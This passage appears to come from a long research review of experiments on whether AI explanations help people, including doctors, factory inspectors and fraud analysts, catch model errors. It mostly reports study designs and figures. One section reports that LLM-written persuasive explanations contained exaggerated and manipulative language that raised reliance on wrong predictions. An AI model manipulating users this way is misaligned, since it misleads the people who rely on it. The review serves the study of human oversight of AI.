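The first experiment tested this with 340 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and half also saw its route. Both groups overrelied on the AI about equally on easy and medium mazes. On hard mazes, which were 50 by 50 cells, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and chose the right exit more often. The researchers had predicted that seeing the route would reduce overreliance on medium mazes too, so it began to help only at a higher difficulty than they expected.

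Later experiments varied the explanation itself. A highlighted line is easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right", and overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers.

The mazes made the model's answers unusually easy to check. Every right answer came with a valid route, and every wrong answer came with a route that passed through a wall. Participants also practised with feedback, so they could learn that a route through a wall meant an error. A feature attribution for a fraud score contains no comparable sign of error. The experiments show that people will use a good check if they are given one, but they don't show that ordinary explanations provide one.

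Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones, so there was no overall gain. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

### Fact-checking with the evidence on the screen

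Much recent work uses explanations written by language models, which can refer to documents as well as to features of the input. *Show me the evidence* tested such explanations on 208 people, who each assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. A language model had labelled each claim true or false, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research, and all of them could open the two documents the model had relied on.

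One group saw the model's verdict and a certainty score, with no explanation. A second group also saw a written argument for the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 69% |
| Case for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 68% |
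| Sources of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 70% |

In the last column, a decision is sound if the participant accepted a right verdict or declined a wrong one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted right or wrong verdicts. The people who read about uncertainty accepted the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, so even if the difference is real, it looks like general caution.

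Declining a verdict is also easier than correcting it. A participant who asked for more research might have known the model was wrong, or might just have been unsure, so the true catch rate could be lower than these figures.

In the groups with written explanations, 55% and 57% of people opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without them. People seem to have used the explanation as a summary, and their accuracy on these eight claims was not measurably lower. It could easily be lower if the summary left out a document that conflicted with its conclusion.

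*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* draws on this same experiment for the finding that people named the evidence as their most useful source. The experiment shows that people will read evidence if it is close at hand. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked on them. The experiment doesn't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions, because every group had it. Measuring that would require another group that saw the verdict without the evidence.

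In a pilot for this experiment, the researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To get them to engage with the AI, the researchers instead asked whether they would use its prediction, and gave them five minutes per claim. This in effect changed the task from investigating the claim to validating the verdict. Only three people took part before the change, but their behavior suggests that an investigator with good evidence and enough time may have little use for the model's explanation.

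### Narratives that persuade

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a threshold. Each saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, whose predictions were right roughly 67–69% of the time for students and 72–76% for incomes. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

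Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. They also followed it more often with the somewhat persuasive version, though that difference was not statistically significant. The extreme version had less effect, perhaps because it sounded too much like a sales pitch. The researchers found exaggerated and manipulative language in it.

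The researchers also split the cases by whether the model was right. With explanations, people's willingness to follow wrong predictions rose at least as much as their willingness to follow right ones. This is weaker evidence than the rise in overall reliance, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and report it as a chart without a significance test. The result fits what Bansal and colleagues found with beer reviews and logic questions.

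At first sight, it is odd that accuracy stayed flat while people followed a mostly accurate model more often. If the model is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 points more of both its right and its wrong answers, their accuracy should rise by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

A gain of 2 points is too small to detect reliably with 80 people per style of explanation. Accuracy would stay the same only if acceptance of wrong answers rose more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. The experiment can't show whether accuracy rose slightly or stayed the same. Either way, the narratives did not help people recognise errors.

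People who saw the extreme version of the persuasive explanation also took the longest to decide, even though the clock started only after the whole explanation had appeared. Fewer people beat the model's accuracy with persuasive explanations (37 of 160) than with a neutral explanation or none (49 of 160), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions on their own, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have scored much higher by always copying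 its answer. Judging by its test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants. The fixed order is also a weakness, because people who have just settled on an answer may not want to change it again.

### Four kinds of explanation for a loan decision

Feature attributions may simply be the wrong kind of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds on the same task with the same model. The 288 participants decided whether to approve eight loan applications, each described by eleven facts. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The remaining four groups saw all of that and one of the following:

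- **Examples:** the three most similar past applications, with the model's prediction for each.
- **Features:** a bar chart of SHAP contributions for and against the prediction.
- **A rule:** an anchor of the kind Alufaisan and colleagues used.
- **Counterfactuals:** three altered versions of the application that would have led the model to the opposite answer.

Cau and Spano expected the bar chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it had no significant advantage. Counterfactuals came closest to helping but also did not meet the strict threshold set in advance.

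An unplanned later analysis separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. The researchers conclude that counterfactuals improved decisions overall but may sometimes confuse people when the model is right. Their coefficients seem to allow a more favourable reading. When the model was wrong, counterfactuals appear to have more than doubled the odds of a correct decision (a log-odds coefficient of 0.87). When it was right, they seem to have made hardly any difference, because the two relevant coefficients almost cancel (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). If so, counterfactuals helped people catch more of the model's errors without increasing wrongful overrides, which is what a validator needs.

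This result is tentative because it came from one of several unplanned comparisons, with about 48 people in each group and only three wrong predictions. The study also describes the group without AI as its baseline. If the coefficients compare counterfactuals with that group, they combine the effect of seeing an explanation with the effect of seeing a prediction. The examples also looked almost identical to the counterfactuals on the screen but had no measurable benefit.

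Counterfactuals could plausibly help reviewers notice poorly supported decisions. If a trivial change to one fact would have got a loan approved, the applicant was close to the approval threshold, and a reviewer may see that the refusal rests on very little. A bar chart does not show this directly. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar chart, so choosing the explanations people rate as clearest could mean choosing the wrong ones.

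The confidence score had the largest effect in the study. Averaged over the groups with AI, people accepted 79% of wrong predictions shown with high confidence, but only 57% of right predictions shown with low confidence. Over all eight cases, they overrode about 23% of the model's wrong predictions and about 31% of its right ones. They were correct in 52% of cases, and would have been correct in 62.5% if they had always agreed with the model.

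The test's design partly explains these results. The researchers deliberately included three errors among the eight applications, more than the model normally makes, and gave two of them a high confidence score. They also told participants that the model was 83% accurate, which was true in general but not for these eight applications. The figures therefore describe how people perform when the confidence score is misleading. But reviewers at work cannot tell when a score is misleading, and none of the explanations came close to compensating for the misleading scores.

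### Whether more accurate attributions teach people more

One defence of attributions is that people have been shown heatmaps that misrepresent the model, which shouldn't be expected to help. Chu and colleagues found little benefit from better heatmaps, but their participants could guess ages without looking at the heatmap.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wiggly lines without labels, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A short peak or valley determined each line's class, and it was hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look, but participants had to inspect the line themselves to see what was there. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines. This task is called forward simulation, and guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

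The researchers varied how much of the highlighted stretch covered the part that mattered.

| Overlap with the part that mattered | Average accuracy | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Average accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps at 70% overlap than at 100%, and reducing overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With perfect heatmaps, some participants worked out the rule and scored very well, while others scored close to chance. With poorer heatmaps, few participants scored very well.

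The accuracy of an attribution heatmap matters when people have no other information. But even with a fully correct heatmap, most people could not describe the pattern the AI was detecting. Some predicted its answers well and still described the wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI's answers only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so someone with a faulty heatmap could not rely on a feeling of understanding.

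The experiment did not directly test whether people catch errors, because the simulated AI never made any. Its task was more like investigating, since the heatmap gave participants a lead and they had to find out what was there. When the heatmap was 30% off target, it lost most of its value. An investigator with other evidence might recover from that, but these participants had none.

### What the pooled estimates mix together

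The two best-known meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, answer different questions. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) looked at whether explanations improve people's decisions. As Marusich and colleagues summarise it, explanations based on features or rules often bring no improvement over the AI's prediction alone. This result concerns the incremental effect of adding an explanation to a prediction, and it matches most of the experiments above.

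*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. Combining tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The estimate measures the effect of combining a person with a model at all, so it is weak evidence about what an explanation adds.

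Both averages cover very different tasks. In the eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people judging the nutritional content of food were right 46% of the time on their own and 74% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With a gap that large, almost anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will make them more accurate, including a random explanation that looks convincing. The same increase in agreement does not improve accuracy when people and the AI are about equally good.

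Average accuracy also doesn't show whether people accepted more right answers or rejected more wrong ones. This literature counts both a highlighted maze route and a heatmap of a face as explanations, so an average effect near zero doesn't mean that every explanation is useless. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about which mushrooms to pick.

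### How far the results carry to work

These experiments are good evidence about cause and effect in checking a model's outputs because they assign reviewers to groups at random. If two groups see the same predictions and differ only in the explanation they get, a difference in their performance can't be due to better reviewers choosing the better tool. The experiments usually find that a prediction helps lay people working from a fixed set of facts, and that a standard explanation adds little.

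Professionals could respond differently because they know more. Participants in the loan experiment rated their experience with such decisions at 1.83 out of 5 on average. Chen and colleagues argue that people need prior knowledge to make use of explanations, which implies that a loan officer might benefit more from the same bar chart. But expertise could also make the chart redundant, or make the officer too quick to dismiss it.

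Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze tasks, so studies that pay little may overstate how often conscientious professionals accept wrong answers. The loan study paid £0.12 for each correct decision, which gave participants little reason to study eleven facts and a set of counterfactuals. But explanations brought no significant gain even when Bansal and colleagues offered people judging reviews a bonus that they could not earn by blindly following the AI.

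Catching a model's errors can be harder at work than in the laboratory for other reasons too. In most of these experiments, the model was wrong in roughly a sixth to a half of cases, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer whose model is wrong in only one case in a hundred may stop looking for errors. Many participants also learned straight away whether they had been right, at least during practice. A bank may not find out for years that a loan was a mistake, and it never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

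The results apply least well to investigating cases, because participants chose from a short list of answers using facts that someone else had collected. They could not call the applicant or ask for another document. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could press a button marked "Do more research", but this ended their work on the claim instead of letting them do the research.

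## Trials with doctors and factory inspectors checking model verdicts

A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like, so an explanation that means nothing to a crowd worker might show a radiologist that the model has made a mistake. Several research groups have tested this by having doctors or factory workers check a model's verdict against the scan or photograph, with or without an explanation, and make the final decision. Heatmaps helped the factory workers a great deal, but the results with doctors are mixed.

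### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. Everyone saw the model's quality score, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each examined 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed a lung lesion, a possible sign of cancer.

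The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items people found and the share of sound items they passed. People can't score well on this measure by passing everything. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
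|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Model alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Catch rate | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Wrongful override rate | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |

Without heatmaps, the factory workers and the radiologists both did worse than the model alone. With heatmaps, both groups did slightly better than the model on average, and 73% of the factory workers beat it. However, the radiologists led only in balanced accuracy. The published rates imply that the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays (90%), while the radiologists were right on about 71% without heatmaps and 79% with them. The radiologists raised many false alarms, which carry little weight in balanced accuracy because clear scans outnumbered scans with lesions by six to one. That weighting is reasonable,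 since missing a lesion does more harm than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan.

The two groups improved in different ways. Factory workers with heatmaps caught more of the model's errors and also overrode fewer of its right answers. Radiologists with heatmaps overrode fewer right answers but also caught fewer errors. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that fall in the catch rate, and it may be chance. Still, there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists recognise a wrong verdict. They gained because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right:

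0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8.0 points of ordinary accuracy

Even in the factory, catching more errors contributed little to the workers' gain in ordinary accuracy. The model seems to have been wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Fewer wrongful overrides added about 5 points, and the higher catch rate added 0.3.

The heatmap probably helped mainly by showing workers where to look. Workers who saw only the score missed about five of the 28 defects, although the model missed only two. Presumably they saw a low score, searched the board for a few seconds, found nothing wrong and passed it. The heatmap did not slow workers down, since both groups took about five seconds per board. Online crowd workers doing the same task gained 6.3 points, nearly as much as the professionals, so people did not need much knowledge of circuit boards to benefit.

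### Skin lesions and brain tumours

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that name what the model found and show where it is. Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. Their model names features that dermatologists already use to tell the two apart, such as thick branching lines or grey patterns, and outlines them on a magnified photograph. The same group later tested an improved version in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025).

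| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 clinicians | 76 dermatologists |
| Explanation | Every feature the model detected | Only the most confident explanation |
| Model's balanced accuracy in testing | 81% | 86.5% |
| Clinicians with the diagnosis only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Clinicians with diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Gain from the explanation | 0.9 points, not significant | 2.8 points, significant |

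Judging by the reported P values, the difference between the gain of 0.9 points and the 2025 gain of 2.8 could easily be chance. If the difference is real, the researchers' explanations are plausible. They suggest that the doctors did better in 2025 because the model was more accurate and they no longer had to go through doubtful explanations or rate their confidence and trust after every image. The 2025 gain is still small, since each doctor diagnosed 16 images and it amounts to less than half an image per doctor.

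In both studies, the doctors diagnosed the images first with the model's diagnosis alone and later with its explanations as well. In the 2025 study, the sessions were at least two weeks apart, and Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few medical images for that long. But practice or greater care in the second session could also have raised accuracy. Having half the doctors start with explanations would have ruled this out. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

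In the 2024 trial, explanations raised doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%, but hardly changed their accuracy. Doctors agreed with 67.9% of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations and 63.0% when they did not. This difference was not significant either, but it gives no sign that explanations helped doctors catch the model's errors. Doctors with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations in the 2024 trial, while years of experience made no difference in the 2025 trial.

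The 2024 model is also relevant to the choice between simple and complex models. A neural network detected the features, but the last step was a rule anyone could read, which called the lesion a melanoma if it had at least two melanoma features. The explanation therefore listed the actual grounds for the verdict. In the 2025 version, the network predicted the diagnosis and the features side by side, so the diagnosis no longer followed from the list. If doctors needed to read the true grounds, the 2024 version should have had an advantage. It showed none, though too much else changed between the studies to rule one out.

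Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of a faithful heatmap in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada to judge from MRI scans whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, was of the most aggressive grade. The researchers compared 16 ways of making heatmaps and chose the one that best reflected the model's decision process. For each of 25 scans, the surgeons first gave their own answer, then saw the model's prediction and then the heatmap, and could change their answer after each.

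In a trial by Jin and colleagues, surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and the model alone scored 88.0%. Surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the model, so most of the improvement came from their answers becoming more like the model's. Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not provide clinical features or reasons that would help surgeons spot a wrong prediction.

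Their published examples show how misleading a heatmap's appearance can be. The surgeons rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. The heatmaps for two right predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1, and those for two wrong predictions scored 4.1 and 6.7. The researchers picked these four to show good and bad heatmaps, and they question the recorded grade of the last tumour. But a surgeon who trusted the model only when the heatmap looked sensible would have rejected one right prediction and accepted one wrong one.

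### Written explanations from GPT-4

A language model can name the clinical features that a heatmap leaves out. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. Each radiologist typed in a diagnosis for every case, which produced 2,020 assessments. One group had no help. The others saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4, an old model by 2026, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

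Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 12.2 points more often than those who had no help. The reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers generated each format with a separate prompt and GPT-4's diagnoses were not equally good in all of them.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were right | Radiologists followed it when both were wrong |
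|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

GPT-4's diagnoses were 75% accurate when shown alone and 80% accurate when shown with reasoning. So up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gain could come from better diagnoses rather than from the explanation.

To compare the formats when the advice was equally good, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were then right 89.6% of the time with the bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Judging from the percentages, only eight cases appear to have been left, so this comparison could have missed a real benefit. In a regression that adjusts for whether the diagnosis and explanation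 were right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with the bare diagnosis. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether step-by-step reasoning helps when the quality of the advice is equal.

The researchers believe that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 about 30% of the time, whether they saw only the diagnosis or the full reasoning. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, 94% followed it. The flawed reasoning clearly did not deter them, though they may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

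The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors are trained to compare possible diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That can't be the whole reason, since many radiologists also stayed with the first item when a better one was listed. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

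### A model that was wrong for a visible reason

In most of these trials, a heatmap could look sensible even when the model's verdict was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether doctors notice when the heatmap is plainly wrong. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe well enough. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians saw six cases with a model's predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and some from a model with a built-in bias. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

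The bias was visible in the heatmaps. According to Michigan Engineering, some highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as bone, that are irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who looked at those areas had good reason to distrust the prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by about 9 with heatmaps, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, and Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the biased model.

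One reason may be that clinicians did not know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, and the researchers think training or written explanations might work better. Training seems worth testing, but written explanations alone seem unlikely to solve the problem, given the results of the GPT-4 trial.

### A review of 51 imaging studies

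The wider literature looks more favourable at first. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found a positive effect, as did 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions and 20 of the 22 that assessed whether explanations were useful in practice.

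The review's figure for decisions doesn't isolate the effect of adding explanations to predictions. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeon trial as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction, as Ud Din and colleagues themselves note in their detailed discussion of the trial. The studies also tend to be small, with a median of ten clinicians. The review does not include the Siemens trial, the two melanoma studies or the test with the biased model.

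The review counted only six studies that directly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation. More detailed explanations made the system harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate than the simplest version did. The review excluded a larger mammography experiment from its count because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details.

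Ud Din and colleagues think examples and named clinical concepts are more promising explanations than heatmaps. Examples include similar past cases and altered images that would change the verdict. The evidence for examples is thin. The study they rate most highly had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and its main results concern understanding, trust and satisfaction. Two studies with doctors did find better decisions. One showed similar cases to 16 readers, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians arguments both for and against a diagnosis.

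The best comparison of heatmaps with concept-based explanations comes from two studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. The studies also differed in design, so the type of explanation may not fully account for the different results. In a study of six clinicians, scores for named attributes and typical examples raised the clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

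### When a highlighted spot settles the question

These results may mean that explanations help when they point to something the expert can see and judge, which is the idea of verifiability applied to images. The circuit board result fits this well, because a worker can look where the heatmap points and see whether a component is missing. The neurosurgeons' result fits too, because their heatmaps coloured parts of the scan without naming any feature that separates one grade of tumour from another. The poor ratings for prostate heatmaps would also fit if those heatmaps pointed to the wrong places.

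In the melanoma studies, the explanations named and outlined features that dermatologists can see, yet the gains were small, possibly because these features are hard to judge. In the 2024 study, clinicians chose the features they saw in each image before they had any help. The choices of two clinicians looking at the same image overlapped by only 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If experts disagree this much about which features are present, a list of features is a weak check on the diagnosis.

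In the Siemens researchers' second experiment, which used chest X-rays, the published rates imply that radiologists with heatmaps accepted at least three in five of the model's false alarms. The heatmaps showed them which area had triggered each alarm, so they should have been able to check that area and dismiss the alarm. One possible reason they didn't is that a faint shadow on an X-ray is probably much harder to rule out than a missing component. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the researchers did not measure how hard the shadows were to judge.

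The results with the biased model contradict the simple version of the account. Any clinician can see that a highlighted bone is not a lung, but the heatmaps gave little protection against the model's errors. They gave clinicians evidence about the model but didn't show what was wrong with the patient. Clinicians had to disregard the prediction and then make the diagnosis alone, and their diagnoses alone were correct only about 73% of the time. A factory worker who checks a highlighted component, by contrast, can see at once whether the model's verdict is right.

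Explanations seem to help people checking a model's verdicts most when they might otherwise overlook something, the explanation shows where it is, and a quick look settles the question. Only the circuit-board task clearly meets all three conditions, so this hypothesis fits the results, but the trials didn't test it. A proper test would give the same professionals some cases where the marked feature settles the question and some where it doesn't, keep the model's accuracy equal across both, and report catch rates separately from wrongful overrides.

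The factory result is also somewhat relevant to investigations, because the workers used the heatmap much as an investigator uses a lead. It showed them where to look, and they judged what was there. But the photograph contained everything they needed, and investigators seldom have all the evidence in one place.

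## Fraud analysts and clinicians working with feature attributions

A fraud analyst has to read a whole case record, whereas a factory worker checking a circuit board can often decide from one spot on a photograph. For each suspicious card payment, the analyst sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items in the basket, the buyer's device and location, the card's history, and the model's risk score. The analyst then approves the payment, declines it or passes it to a senior colleague.

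This work lies between validating and investigating. It resembles validating because the file is fixed and the decision is close to yes or no, but the model often gives no verdict to accept or override. At the online retailer in the two experiments below, a tree ensemble scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments below 500 and rejects those above 617, apart from a few that special rules send to analysts. The analysts mostly see the payments in between, whose scores are inconclusive, and must work out from the record what probably happened. If they escalate a payment, a senior colleague investigates it in the full sense, by doing further research or contacting the customer.

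Catch rates and wrongful override rates make little sense when the model has no clear answer, so these experiments report how many frauds the analysts stopped and how many legitimate payments they blocked.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Three professional analysts reviewed real past payments, half of them fraudulent. They first saw only the record, then the record with the model's score, and finally both with a feature attribution. The attribution listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Each attribution came from LIME or from one of two methods for tree ensembles, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter.

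The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the record alone. When they also saw the model's score, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to chance. With attributions it was between 56.5% and 59.7%, so the explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. However, the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts still did no better than they had without the model. The score cut the average decision time from 59.5 seconds to 44.6, and with attributions it was between 43.0 and 50.3 seconds.

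*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their real job. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the true rate among those the analysts review. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300, and the analysts could now escalate a payment as well as approve or decline it. The researchers also measured the money lost through wrong decisions.

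They added two placebo explanations in the same format as the real ones. One listed features picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Mean time (seconds) | Accuracy | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Possible revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
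| Record only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Record and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| With random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

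This time the score cut the mean decision time by 28 seconds and raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and both changes were significant. None of the three attribution methods improved accuracy or reduced losses compared with the score alone. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, and the placebos performed about as well as the real attributions.

The share of frauds stopped was about ten percentage points lower with attributions than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference was seven or eight payments and was not statistically significant. The share was just as low with the placebos, which suggests that the content of the attributions did not cause the difference.

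The times need some care, because Amarasinghe and colleagues charged ten minutes for every escalated payment to cover the senior analyst's work. If the published averages include that charge, as they appear to, most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with the record alone and 2.2% with the score. At 600 seconds each, that accounts for

(0.059 − 0.022) × 600 = 22 seconds

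of the 28 saved. Taking out the charge leaves about 44 seconds per payment with the record alone, 38 with the score, and 42 to 49 with real attributions. So the attributions used up the small amount of reading time that the score had saved.

### Counting the cost of a wrong decision

Accuracy counts blocking an honest customer's purchase and approving a fraudulent purchase as equally bad errors. The second experiment used percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers set its values from sales data and conversations with the analysts.

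Take a payment of $100. If it is honest and the analyst approves it, the shop makes the sale and can expect another $300 from the customer in later years. If the analyst declines it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business:

0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80 lost

If the payment is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, the measure counts a loss of three times its value, or $300. This covers the goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a fraudulent payment costs nothing.

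Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the payment is fraudulent. Approving it would lose $90 on average (0.3 × $300), and declining it would lose $56 (0.7 × $80). The analyst should decline, although the payment is probably legitimate. With these values, declining is better whenever the chance of fraud is above about 21%. An analyst who wanted the highest accuracy would decline only when it was above 50%.

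Someone who approved every payment in this experiment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all payments were the same size, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, while the analysts lost between 8.9% and 11.6%.

The score also reduced losses less than its effect on accuracy suggests. With the score, analysts blocked fewer honest customers but stopped about the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistake. Losses fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. The researchers tried many other values for the costs and found no significant difference in losses between any of the conditions.

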